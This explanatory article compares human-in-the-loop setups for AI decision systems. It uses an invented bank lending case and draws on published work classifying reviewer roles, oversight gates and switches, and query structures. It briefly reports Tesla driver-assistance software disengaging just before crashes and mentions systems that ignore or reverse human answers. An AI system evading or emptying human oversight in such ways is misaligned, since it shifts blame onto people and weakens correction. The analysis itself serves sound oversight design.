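# Human-in-the-loop setups for AI decision systems: comparing them, finding where they fail, and assigning legal and moral responsibility

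## What a human-in-the-loop setup is and why organisations use one

A human-in-the-loop setup is any arrangement in which a person monitors, approves, changes or helps to produce an AI system's output while the system is in use. A doctor who decides whether to act on a diagnostic tool's finding works in one, as do a pilot who shares a flight with an autopilot and a lawyer who changes a document-review tool's search terms during a search. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how the law treats such setups, cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government.

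*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where it means an operator who must prevent harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means a person who authorises a grave act; and to machine learning, where it means a person whose feedback trains a model. The machine-learning sense causes a good deal of confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that computer scientists use the phrase for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator's work goes into the model before anyone applies for the job. Only the manager takes part in a decision about a particular applicant, so only the manager belongs to a human-in-the-loop setup as defined above.

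Mitchell and colleagues name three reasons organisations give for having a human in the loop: to prevent harmful operations, to put ethical priorities into practice and to comply with the law. These reasons can conflict, which is much of why setups are hard to compare.

### How an automated decision comes about

In an invented example, a bank uses an AI system to decide 10,000 credit applications a month. The system gets 5% of them wrong, or 500 a month. One credit officer reviews 500 cases a day, so the month's applications take 20 working days, and an eight-hour day allows 57.6 seconds per case. On average, 25 of each day's cases are wrong, and the files don't show which ones.

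Each loan application passes through four steps. The applicant's income, debts and payment history form the input. The model turns the input into an output, here a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. A rule turns the score into a decision, approving applications above a threshold and refusing those below it. The effect is that the applicant either gets the loan or doesn't.

The officer can enter at any of these steps. Early on, the officer can supply information for the model to use. Once the score exists, the officer can read it and decide in place of the rule, or can hold back a decision the rule has already made. After the decision takes effect, the officer can still look for patterns in past decisions and have the system changed. Baum and Laux regard the ability to step in before a particular output takes effect as more important than speed. If a bank holds all its decisions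 until a Friday review, the process is slow, but the reviewer can still change any decision before it affects the applicant. If the bank audits decision letters only after posting them, the audit can only improve later decisions.

The officer's role at the bank comes in five versions.

| Setup | What the officer does | Where the officer enters |
|---|---|---|
| A | Releases the system's decision or stops it; a stopped case stays undecided | Between decision and effect |
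| B | Sees the system's score and makes the final decision | Between output and decision |
| C | Answers the system's questions during the assessment; each answer affects what it does next | While the system produces the output |
| D | Can change a decision within 24 hours, after which it takes effect | Between decision and effect |
| E | Audits a weekly sample of decisions that took effect at once, and can have the system adjusted | After the effect |

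Some public administrations use systems much like Setup B. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend. The system makes an assessment, then a human decision-maker presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it. Users agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time. Agreement that high can come from a good system or from people confirming out of habit, so the figure alone is not evidence that the reviewers correct anything.

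### Who chooses what

Four parties matter in every setup. The provider is the organisation that develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. Baum and Laux take the names "provider" and "deployer" from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The deployer usually employs the reviewer, the individual who monitors, approves or changes outputs. The affected person is whoever the decision affects, which in the example is the applicant.

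In the example, a software company supplies the system and chooses the model and most of the interface, including whether the officer sees only a score or also the factors behind it. The bank sets the workload, at 500 cases a day, and decides the officer's training and authority. The officer chooses how to answer in each case within those limits. The applicant chooses what to write on the form and perhaps whether to complain.

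Mitchell and colleagues argue that everyone who builds or uses a system should share in overseeing it, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. Their evidence concerns chatbots and the AI agents that followed them, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Companies tell users of these products to "review" and "double-check" the output but give them hardly any means of doing it well. A bank officer is an employee, not a customer, but can face the same problem if the bank adds a review duty without changing the officer's screen or workload.

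Crootof and colleagues similarly complain that lawmakers tend to look only at the person nearest to the decision, who is easy to find and therefore easy to regulate. This overlooks the engineers who set a system's confidence thresholds and the managers who order staff to use it. Who counts as in the loop also depends on how broadly one defines the task. A lift that only has to move the cabin up and down has had no human in the loop since lift operators left, but if its task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Likewise, the officer at the bank may be the only human involved in deciding one application, but whoever set the approval threshold helped decide all 10,000.

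### The jobs a reviewer may have

Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a lawmaker might want a person in such a process to do. They call the list illustrative, and one person often does several at once.

The most obvious reason to put a human in the loop is to correct the system's output, which can be wrong in three ways. The system may have the facts wrong. It may be right about people in general but wrong about this person. For example, a model that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The output may also fit the data well but reflect a prejudice that society rejects.

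Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that could decide people had committed fraud without human review. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when no answer came. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although 44% is still a very high error rate and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

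Two other jobs concern how the system runs. In a resilience job, the person takes over from the machine or shuts it down when it malfunctions, as a pilot would if the autopilot put the plane into a dive. In a friction job, the person is there to slow the system down. For example, requiring a human to approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading considerably.

Justification and dignity are reasons for human involvement that concern the person affected by a decision. Someone who loses a job or a parole hearing wants reasons, partly to contest them, and many algorithms cannot give reasons that satisfy anyone. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. However, human involvement may make a decision more acceptable even when the reasons given for it are inaccurate. The strong form of the dignity argument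 holds that a machine's judgment on a weighty matter treats a person as an object, and that a human's involvement is respectful in itself. A weaker form holds that the human matters because of what he or she does, such as listening to the applicant's side.

Organisations also use human reviewers so that someone is accountable for decisions. It may be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But an organisation can also assign responsibility to someone who has none of these, whom Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge". In sixteen known cases, Tesla's driver-assistance software switched itself off less than one second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in control when it was too late to prevent it.

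The last three jobs have little to do with the quality of the decision. A stand-in shows the public that someone has acted on the risks of automation. A "warm body" is there to preserve employment, for the worker's sake. An interface worker helps people who would struggle to use the system directly, as when a tax adviser types a client's answers into a program.

### Why a comparison must first name the job

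Human reviewers need different things depending on their role. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, as Crootof and colleagues observe. A reviewer who has to justify a decision honestly needs insight into how the system reached it, but does not need the power to change it. A reviewer who is there to absorb liability, known as a "liability sponge", only has to be present.

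The same setup can therefore do one job well and another badly. In Setup A, the officer can stop a wrongful refusal, but the applicant still has no loan, so the correction is at best partial. Setup A works reasonably well as friction, and it gives the bank a name to put beside every decision. In Setup B, the officer has full power to correct decisions but a poor basis for justifying them if the screen shows only a number. In Setup E, an officer might find in the weekly sample that the system underrates the self-employed, and a single adjustment could then help every later self-employed applicant. The officer in Setup B, who has 57.6 seconds per case, may never notice the pattern. But Setup E does not help the self-employed people whom the bank refused last week, and nobody has listened to them.

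*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but failed to correct its errors. In an online experiment, 292 people did a prediction task and chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate participant. Some had to hand over the prediction entirely, while others could monitor and adjust the recommendation. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell. The participants were volunteers at an unfamiliar task, and trained loan officers might do better, but an organisation that judged the design only by uptake would have called it a success.

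How much each job matters also depends on the field. Crootof and colleagues note that an incoming missile is not owed a human decision about whether to shoot it down, whereas a society might keep human judges in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the professional services firm Marsh McLennan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advise organisations to decide what the job is meant to achieve before choosing who does it. A reviewer appointed for accuracy must know the subject matter, one appointed for transparency must understand how the AI system works, and one appointed for legal compliance must know the rules.

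Organisations have reasons to stay vague about what a human reviewer is for. No company will announce that it employs someone to take the blame, and professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily say they correct errors. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply lighter scrutiny to organisations that give a well-defended description of the reviewer's job and penalise those that refuse to give one. A bank could still write down "error correction" and give the officer 57.6 seconds to do it, but an inspector would at least know to test whether the officer corrects errors.

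### In, on and out of the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the everyday labels for these setups. A human *in* the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, and a human *on* the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary. When the human is *out of* the loop, the system runs without human intervention. A human *in command* determines how the system works at a high level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar role, *over* the loop, for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results.

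The label for Setup D depends on whose definition is used. The officer has 24 hours to change a decision before it takes effect. The officer is in the loop by Crootof and colleagues' definition, because a person can change an individual decision, but on the loop by Baum and Laux's, because the decision takes effect without human action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reserves "in" for a person who approves each decision and "on" for one who steps in on exceptions. By that standard, the label may depend on whether the officer opens all 500 files or only those that customers complain about, even though the post and the setup are the same.

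*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues against describing decision systems as loops. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller and instructions travel back to the machine, but the paper argues that a credit decision has no such return path. It adds that the phrase "human in the loop" confuses acting with being informed, since a person in a control loop acts, while a colleague who is "kept in the loop" receives information and normally does nothing with it. The paper calls the reassuring use of the phrase "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and advises anyone who encounters it to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

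Even where everyone agrees that a system has a human in the loop, the label doesn't indicate how much the human can change. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner in a car. One driver can only accept or reject a single route that the planner has already fixed, another can choose among several, and a third works out the journey with the planner, starting with where and when to travel. All three drivers are in the loop in the ordinary sense.

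## Classifying a setup by what the human's answers can change

The three drivers with a route planner differ in how much of the journey they can change. Chiodo and colleagues try to make that difference precise by finding every point at which a person can put something into the process, then working out whether different answers there could lead to different results. They presented their paper in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. It uses tools from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. The paper is almost entirely theoretical and reports no experiment comparing the setups it ranks.

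### Programs that can ask for help

An oracle machine is a program that can ask an outside source, the oracle, questions and use the answers to continue. Alan Turing described the first one in his doctoral thesis. According to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), Turing's machine could repeatedly pass a number it had worked out to a hypothetical external device. Nobody needs to know how the device finds its answers.

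No ordinary program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve it by passing the question to the oracle. But even that machine can't determine, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it will stop. The theory of oracle machines studies which problems become solvable with a given kind of help.

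In textbooks the oracle is usually another mathematical problem, but some earlier work had already treated it as a person. *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) suggests that Turing himself had a human in mind, so that a call to the oracle would represent human help to the machine. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, built a model of computation that includes a human, in order to classify how hard AI problems are. Chiodo and colleagues instead keep the human the same and compare the ways of connecting that human to a machine.

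They split every setup into two parts, a program and a human. The program, T, contains everything the developer has settled in advance: the calculations, when to ask the human a question, and what to do with each possible answer. They treat the human as a function, f, meaning only that each question gets some answer.

T runs by itself until a step requires the human's input. It then writes a question on a separate "oracle tape", the human's answer replaces the question, and T continues from there. When T stops, the output is whatever is on the oracle tape. Mayr (2023) uses the same definition in *Oracles and relativization*, university lecture notes, and points out that the oracle solves its problem in a single step, however hard it is. In Setup B, the question is the score on the officer's screen. The officer answers "approve" or "refuse" and T stops, so that answer is the decision.

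The developer doesn't know what the officer will say, so T alone produces a computation tree for each application rather than a single result. The tree runs in a straight line while the program works alone and forks wherever the human can answer in more than one way. Each branch ends in an output, unless the program never finishes. Specifying a particular human, f, selects one path through the tree.

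Chiodo and colleagues add two rules to fit real setups. The human may answer any question with an emergency stop, which halts the program immediately with no output. An interruption counts as an answer even when unprompted, because it has the same effect on the computation.

### Real queries and the three classes

Some of the answers a human gives have no effect on the system's output. For example, an officer might fill in a comment field that the system stores but never uses. To exclude such cases, Chiodo and colleagues define a real query as a fork in the tree whose branches don't all lead to the same set of possible outputs.

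Let O(a) be the set of outputs that are still possible after the human gives answer a. A query is real if O(a) ≠ O(b) for at least two possible answers a and b. The emergency stop doesn't count as an answer. In Setup B, O(approve) contains only an approval and O(refuse) contains only a refusal, so the query is real. For the unused comment field, O is the same whatever the officer types.

If a setup has queries but none of them is real, the human is doing *trivial monitoring*. The human can stop the process but can't otherwise affect the output. The program then computes a total function, a rule that assigns an output to every input.

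A setup is an *endpoint action* if it has exactly one real query and the answer to it is the final output. It corresponds to a many-one reduction, which converts each case of one problem into a single question about another and takes the answer unaltered. As a formula, the decision on application x is

g(x) = f(h(x)),

where h is everything the system does before the officer's screen appears, f is the officer's judgment and g is the resulting decision. The formula also shows a weakness of Setup B. If the screen shows only a score, then two applicants with the same score have the same h(x). The officer has no way to tell them apart, however different their circumstances are.

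An *involved interaction* has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. It corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program can make as many queries as it needs and base each one on earlier answers. Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, and a total function needs no oracle. Chiodo and colleagues therefore require that an endpoint action not amount to a total function and that an involved interaction not amount to a many-one reduction.

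They leave aside systems that have the human out of the loop.

### Classifying the bank's five setups

Someone who knows how a system works can apply these definitions in six steps.

1. Decide where the process begins and what counts as its output.
2. List every point at which a person can put something in, whether or not the system asks for it. If there are none, the human is out of the loop.
3. List the possible answers at each point and cross out any that only halts the process.
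4. Beside each remaining answer, write the outputs that can still follow.
5. Mark a query as real if these sets of outputs differ.
6. Count the real queries on each path. If there are none, the setup is trivial monitoring. If there is one and its answer is the output, the setup is an endpoint action. If there are more, it is an involved interaction.

For the invented bank, the results are as follows.

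| Setup | Answers that remain after step 3 | Outputs that can follow | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | The system's decision | Trivial monitoring |
| B | Approve, or refuse | Approval, or refusal | Endpoint action |
| C | Job is secure, or job is not secure; then a further question | Full or half loan, or half loan or refusal | Involved interaction |
| D | Leave the decision, or change it | The system's decision, or a different one | Endpoint action |
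| E, for one application | None | The system's decision | Human out of the loop |
| E, for a year of lending | Each week: leave the system as it is, or adjust it | Different sets of later decisions | Involved interaction |

The entry for Setup C assumes that the system can grant the full loan, grant half of it or refuse. The system first asks the officer whether the applicant's job looks secure. If the officer says yes, the system can still grant the full loan or half of it, and it asks whether the repayments would leave the household enough to live on. If the officer says no, the system can only grant half or refuse, and it asks whether the applicant could keep paying through a few months without work. Each answer changes which outcomes remain possible, so every path contains two real queries.

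In Setup D, the officer's silence counts as an answer because it lets the system's decision stand. Setups B and D therefore belong to the same class, even though only Setup D can produce a decision without the officer.

Setup E has two entries because the result depends on where step 1 draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux observe the same about their own classification. The weekly audit comes too late to change any application in the sample, but if the process is a year of lending, the officer has 52 chances to change later lending. A bank that describes its officer as deeply involved in its lending could therefore be accurate about the year as a whole but still mislead every individual applicant.

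Even the yearly entry is disputable. Chiodo and colleagues exclude human input into training and development, so their method fits a weekly change to a running system's approval threshold better than an instruction to retrain the model.

### Where the classification gives odd results

Whether a query is real depends on the rest of the computation, as Chiodo and colleagues show with a puzzle. A program has to guess a whole number n, given only that n is the sum of two whole numbers, m and k. Its first query to the human is whether m is even. The answer rules out no value of n, because k could still bring the total to any number, so this query isn't real. Its second query is whether k is even. Together with the first answer, the second settles whether n is even or odd, so the second query is real. Without the first query, though, the second would have ruled nothing out either. Chiodo and colleagues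 conclude that a question has substance only insofar as it leads to a real query.

This can easily happen in a system with two possible outputs. Suppose Setup C could only approve or refuse, and began by asking whether the applicant's income is seasonal. If the officer says yes, the system asks whether average pay over the year would cover the repayments. If the officer says no, it asks whether last month's pay would. Both approval and refusal are still possible after the opening question, so only the follow-up counts as real and Setup C drops to an endpoint action. But the opening answer may decide the case for a ski instructor who applies in August, because their average pay could cover the repayments when last month's pay would not.

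The result therefore depends on how finely one describes the output. If the bank treats a refusal based on last month's pay and a refusal based on average pay as different outputs, the answer to the opening question can again change the output. A comparison of two setups means little unless it uses the same list of outputs for both.

A fixed series of questions causes another difficulty, because a developer can merge the questions into a single query. The three-outcome version of Setup C asks the officer two questions per case. The bank could instead have the officer answer all three possible questions on one form, and the system would use the two answers it needs. Every applicant would get the same result as before if the officer's answers didn't change. Chiodo and colleagues accept that such a setup amounts to one real query followed by a trivial calculation. They rank it below the involved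 interactions that use the full power of a Turing reduction, in which nobody can say beforehand how many questions the program will ask.

They also place it slightly above endpoint action, because even a trivial step after the answer can make a problem solvable. In the halting problem, for example, a machine must determine whether a program stops. Suppose it can ask an oracle whether the program runs for ever. The machine can solve the problem by asking once and reversing the answer, but it can't solve it with this oracle if it must hand over the answer unaltered.

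This leaves a gap between the classes. If the officer answers one question about job security and the system then calculates the decision, there is only one real query, but its answer isn't the output. Chiodo and colleagues knowingly left out such intermediate types to study the simplest and the most complicated forms of involvement. That is reasonable for a theory, but a bank could easily build such a system, and an auditor would have no label for it.

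Merging questions also has a practical limit. Twenty yes/no questions about a journey can pick out one route from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In theory, the route planner could instead show the driver all of these routes in a list, but reading it at one route per second would take about twelve days. The two designs are computationally much the same, but a driver could use only the questions. Chiodo and colleagues use this comparison to make the point that people don't operate like abstract oracles.

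### What the tree can't show

The tree describes what a human could change, but an actual human may change much less. Suppose the officer in Setup B approves everyone who scores above 600 and refuses everyone else. An officer with less than a minute per case has good reason to do this. The whole setup then computes a total function, with the officer as one of its parts, and the bank could easily program the same rule. Chiodo and colleagues explain the European court ruling on the credit scorer SCHUFA as a case where an endpoint action slipped back to trivial monitoring.

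This is in some tension with Chiodo and colleagues' own definition, under which a query is real because of the branches in the tree. Both branches still exist when the officer always follows the score. Setup B therefore has one real query by design, though the officer's conduct means it might as well have none. An assessment needs both findings, and only the first can be read from the system's specification. Chiodo and colleagues also mention that a program could ask the human what one plus one is. That query would be real if the answer affected the output, even though the program could have done the sum itself.

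The definition also doesn't show whether an answer works in the direction the human intended. Chiodo and colleagues warn of systems that ignore answers or reverse them. The test for a real query correctly excludes ignored answers, but reversed answers pass because the branches still lead to different outputs. A bank could produce a milder version of this reversal by accident. An officer might record that an applicant has just come out of hospital, hoping the bank will be more patient, but the model might treat the entry as a sign of risk and lower the applicant's score.

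Even counting the real queries can be hard. Chiodo and colleagues note that anyone can show that a human is present, but showing that the program always puts a real query to that human requires an analysis of the whole process. The bank can check a form with three questions by hand. With a large model from an outside supplier, it may only be able to rerun old applications with different answers and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the answer mattered in that case, but even if a thousand reruns change nothing, an answer might still matter in some case the bank didn't try.

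The most debatable part of the definition is the rule that a stop doesn't count. Suppose the system in Setup A approves a home loan and the officer stops it. The buyer loses the house just as if the bank had refused. The officer can therefore block any approval but can't reverse a refusal, which is a lot of power for a role called trivial monitoring. If the bank added "undecided" to its list of outputs and counted a stop as an answer that leads to that output, Setup A would become an endpoint action.

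Chiodo and colleagues call the ability to halt a process a crucial safety role, although they describe its effect on the computation as "trivial". They also point out that a person can often recognise that something is wrong without being able to produce the right answer, which gives stopping an advantage over correcting. Jakob Andersen and Walid Maalej published ten design patterns for human-in-the-loop systems in 2024, and according to Chiodo and colleagues, none of them lets the human abort the task instead of correcting it. Those patterns in effect require a human who can do the task as well as the machine. For some jobs, a setup in the lowest class may therefore suit the available staff better than one in a higher class.

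### Why Chiodo and colleagues rank involved interaction highest

Their first argument is that an involved interaction lets the same human help solve more problems. Suppose the bank has ten applications and money for one loan. Its system can't judge which application is strongest, and its officer can say which of two is stronger but can't weigh ten at once. If the system can ask the officer only one question, it can only find the better of two applications. If it can ask nine, it can run a knockout tournament and find the best of all ten, even though the officer's ability hasn't changed.

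This reverses the usual way of ranking reductions. Mathematicians normally start with a problem and ask which oracles would be enough to solve it. They call a many-one reduction the stronger of the two because it shows that one question is enough, with the answer used unaltered. For an organisation, this is a drawback, because an endpoint action that picks the best of ten applications needs an officer who can compare all ten at once. Chiodo and colleagues start with the human, since a developer has little influence over how the reviewer will answer, and ask which problems that human can help to solve. On that view, the setup that allows more questions can solve at least as many problems, because it can always be used with just one question.

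Their other argument is about what the human learns. Any question a program shows a person has to include some information about the program's current state in terms the person can understand. Trivial monitoring leaves the whole computation as one black box, whereas an involved interaction divides it into a chain of smaller boxes with intelligible questions between them. If a credit system displays a question about whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, the officer learns that postcodes may affect the assessment and can object before any decision is made. The officer can also bring in values that the developer didn't anticipate. Chiodo and colleagues expect these effects to make the setup safer and more reliable, but they add that a longer chain makes it harder to attribute responsibility for the result.

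The argument about transparency is weaker than the one about solvability. A question reveals a topic, but not necessarily how much weight the answer will get. Between a question about postcodes and one about savings, the system could use an applicant's first name without anyone seeing. Ten questions would show the officer ten moments in the process, with no assurance that these were the ones that mattered. The claim that the remaining black boxes shrink as the questions multiply holds if the program spreads its work fairly evenly between the questions. But a developer could also put a large opaque model in one gap and surround it with harmless questions.

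### Whether more questions lead to better decisions

The argument about solvability also depends on the answers being correct. In computability theory, an oracle for a problem always gives the correct answer, so extra questions can't do harm. A human can give a wrong answer, and each extra question adds another chance of error.

Suppose that a correct decision requires ten correct answers, that the officer gets each one right 95% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The officer then gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With twenty questions, this falls to about 36%. In the invented example, the bank's system gets 95% of its decisions right on its own, so a ten-question design with these numbers would be far worse than having no officer. To get all ten answers right 95% of the time, the officer would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each.

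These numbers describe an unfavourable case. Many systems don't need every answer to be correct, and a wrong answer about savings may not change the decision. Errors may also cluster. If the officer makes mistakes only on a few confusing files, and gets every question about those files wrong, then all ten answers are right in 95% of cases. Narrow questions are also often easier than broad ones. An officer who judges whole applications correctly 80% of the time might judge job security correctly 98% of the time, in which case several narrow questions could work better than a single broad one.

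Asking more questions can also correct errors. If three officers answer each question independently and the bank uses the majority answer, the accuracy of each answer rises from 95% to about 99.3%, and all ten majority answers are right in about 93% of cases. But the bank pays for thirty answers per application. Asking the same officer three times would cost as much and help less, since someone who has misread a payslip will probably misread it again.

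Time is the other constraint. An oracle answers in one step, and Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave resource limits out of their formal treatment. The bank's officer has 57.6 seconds per application, which would allow 5.8 seconds for each of ten questions or 2.9 seconds for each of twenty. If the bank moved from Setup B to a long version of Setup C without hiring anyone, the officer would in theory gain more influence over each decision but have hardly any time to use it.

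Chiodo and colleagues anticipate the objection that their model treats people as infallible. They reply that it describes the setup and assumes nothing about how well the human performs. The function f can give wrong answers, change its answers with the time of day, and stand for several people who take turns. They cite research in which radiologists read prostate scans more pessimistically as the day went on. The human could even flip a coin each morning to choose that day's moral outlook. Calling the human fixed means only that the developer can't control the answers and has to design T to work as well as possible with them.

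This reply successfully defends the classification. Steps 1 to 6 are about what different answers could lead to, whether or not those answers are good, so Setup B is an endpoint action however well or badly the officer does the job.

It does much less to support the ranking. The claim that an involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety is about results, and results depend on f. Chiodo and colleagues compare their human to the oracle of a random machine, a program that draws its oracle by chance. Any particular draw may produce a wrong output, but the design works because most draws lead to the correct one. A mathematician who builds a random machine can prove that most draws do, but nobody has a comparable proof for credit officers. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that long exchanges can tire people and let biases build up from one answer to the next, and they describe involved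 interactions as an imperfect solution.

*Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) gives a formal treatment of programs with an unreliable oracle, which draws its answers from probability distributions that depend on the context. The oracle is an AI system, but the same approach would suit an officer whose accuracy varies with workload and time of day. The bank would then compare Setup B and Setup C by how likely each is to reach the right decision with its actual officers, and it would have to measure how often those officers answer each kind of question correctly.

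## Classifying a setup by whether it can run without the human

In Setup B, the bank has no decision until the officer makes one. In Setup D, the system's decision takes effect after 24 hours even if the officer is on holiday. Chiodo and colleagues' count of real queries puts both setups in the same class. Baum and Laux distinguish them by classifying human roles according to whether the process could have produced its output if the human had contributed nothing. They support their scheme with argument and examples but no experiment.

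### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux call a person a "human in the loop" only if the decision process can't produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare the person to a gate, because the process stops until the person acts.

They call the other role "human on the loop" and compare it to a switch. The process must always produce an effective output when nobody steps in from outside, and the person must have at least one way to prevent, change or override that output, or to change the process itself.

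The person's role depends on what would happen if they did nothing, not on what they usually do. If no decision would take effect, the person is a gate. If a decision would take effect but the person could have prevented or changed it, they are a switch. If they could not have prevented or changed it, they are neither a gate nor a switch.

A system's output can exist without being "effective." Suppose the system writes a refusal letter that the bank can't post until the officer signs it. The letter does nothing without a signature, so the officer is a gate, even if they sign every letter unread. If the letters go out automatically but the officer can pull one first, the officer is a switch. When the officer reads every letter and pulls none, the applicants receive exactly what they would have received without the officer. Baum and Laux still see a point in such monitoring, because the officer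 would have stopped a defective letter.

The choice between a gate and a switch matters when the review falls behind. Suppose the officer at the invented bank gets through only 300 of the day's 500 cases. In Setups A and B, 200 applicants wait, and the queue grows by 200 every day the shortage lasts. In Setup D, nobody waits longer than 24 hours, but the system decides those 200 cases alone and, at a 5% error rate, gets about ten wrong. Managers will soon hear about a queue, but they may never hear about the wrong decisions.

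### Why one step on a scale can change the role

An older approach, published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, ranks setups on a scale of ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without regard for the human. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

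These levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux point out that the human's role differs in kind between them. When approval is required, the machine cannot act until the human agrees (the human is a gate), whereas with a veto window it acts unless the human stops it (the human is a switch). This distinction supplements the scale, which ranks only how much authority the machine has.

A bank could cross this line almost by accident, for example by changing Setup A so that decisions go out after an hour unless the officer stops them. The screen and its buttons would stay the same, and a manager might reasonably describe the change as a way to reduce waiting times. But when the officer is away for more than an hour, decisions that used to wait could now go out without review.

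*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a similar break near the top of its five-level scale, which names each level after the user's role. At level 4, the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. At level 5, the user is an "observer", who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, so this level is a switch setup. Level 4 has a gate for the actions that need permission, but the agent takes its other steps alone, so calling all of level 4 a gate would exaggerate the user's control.

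With experience, users also act less as gates and more as switches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let agents act without individual approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. How often they interrupt doesn't show whether they catch more errors this way.

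### When a switch can act

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for a switch:

- *Synchronous*: the person can step in before a particular output takes effect. Setup D works this way, as does a Friday review that comes before the bank releases its decisions.
- *Asynchronous*: the person reviews outputs that have already taken effect and changes how the system will behave in future, as in Setup E.
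- *Anticipatory*: the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves. A bank officer might forbid the system to refuse anyone over a single missed payment, then tighten the rule if the system finds other pretexts.

Only a synchronous switch can change an individual decision. When the officer in Setup D turns a refusal into an approval, the officer is as necessary to that decision as a gate is to every decision. The officer in Setup E opens the file after the applicant has received the refusal, so the bank could help that applicant only by reopening the case and making a new decision.

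Baum and Laux extend this limit to anticipatory switches, because a rule set in advance acts on the process and not on a single decision. Such a rule can still determine how an individual case ends. If the rule about missed payments saves an applicant from refusal, the applicant gets the loan because of the person who wrote the rule. But that person couldn't look at the applicant's file and decide to make an exception, so the limit is on the power to treat one case differently.

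Baum and Laux count a choice as anticipatory control only if someone makes it for a specific deployment, while the provider is operating the system, and can revise it based on the results. A threshold that a supplier fixed permanently before selling the software doesn't qualify. Without these conditions, ordinary programming would also count, because every design choice limits what a system does later. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops this form of control for AI agents, whose actions may not be feasible to review in real time.

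*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between single decisions and future behaviour, and argues for several layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer might notice that the model's performance is drifting and retrain it. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. On this view, Setup E lacks a real-time layer, however well the officer does the audit.

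An asynchronous switch can also be hard on the reviewer. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors' feedback on the assistant's behaviour reached the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. A new filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing them gave the tutors a sense of community, but neither let them see whether their feedback made any difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't replace a working connection between the reviewer's corrections and the system.

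Eight tutors on one course are too few to show how common this problem is. Faas and colleagues classify the tutors' role as asynchronous, but that label may not fit. By Baum and Laux's definition, a switch must be able to change something, and while the lecturer withheld the feedback, only the lecturer could change the assistant. The officer in Setup E would be in the same position if the software supplier filed the officer's requests and never acted on them.

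### Whether the reviewer judges independently

Two officers can hold the same position in a process and form their judgments quite differently, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension for how the human's judgment is formed. In what they call complementary intelligence, the machine may supply information, but the human's judgment is independent because the human could in principle reach it by other means. In hybrid intelligence, the machine shapes the judgment, and the human couldn't have formed it without the machine's way of representing the situation.

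Both kinds of judgment can occur in either a gate or a switch. In a gate, a judge who weighs a reoffending risk score against the facts of the case and the law judges independently. A surgeon who operates with AI-generated tissue boundaries projected into the field of view doesn't, because those boundaries would be invisible without the system. In a switch, a supervisor watching warehouse robots on camera may step in using their own knowledge of the warehouse. An intensive-care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have learned to recognise danger the way the system does, a habit that persists even when the doctor overrides an alert.

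The difference matters most when the human is there as an independent check. An officer who has learned what a bad risk looks like from thousands of the system's scores may misjudge the same applicants the system does.

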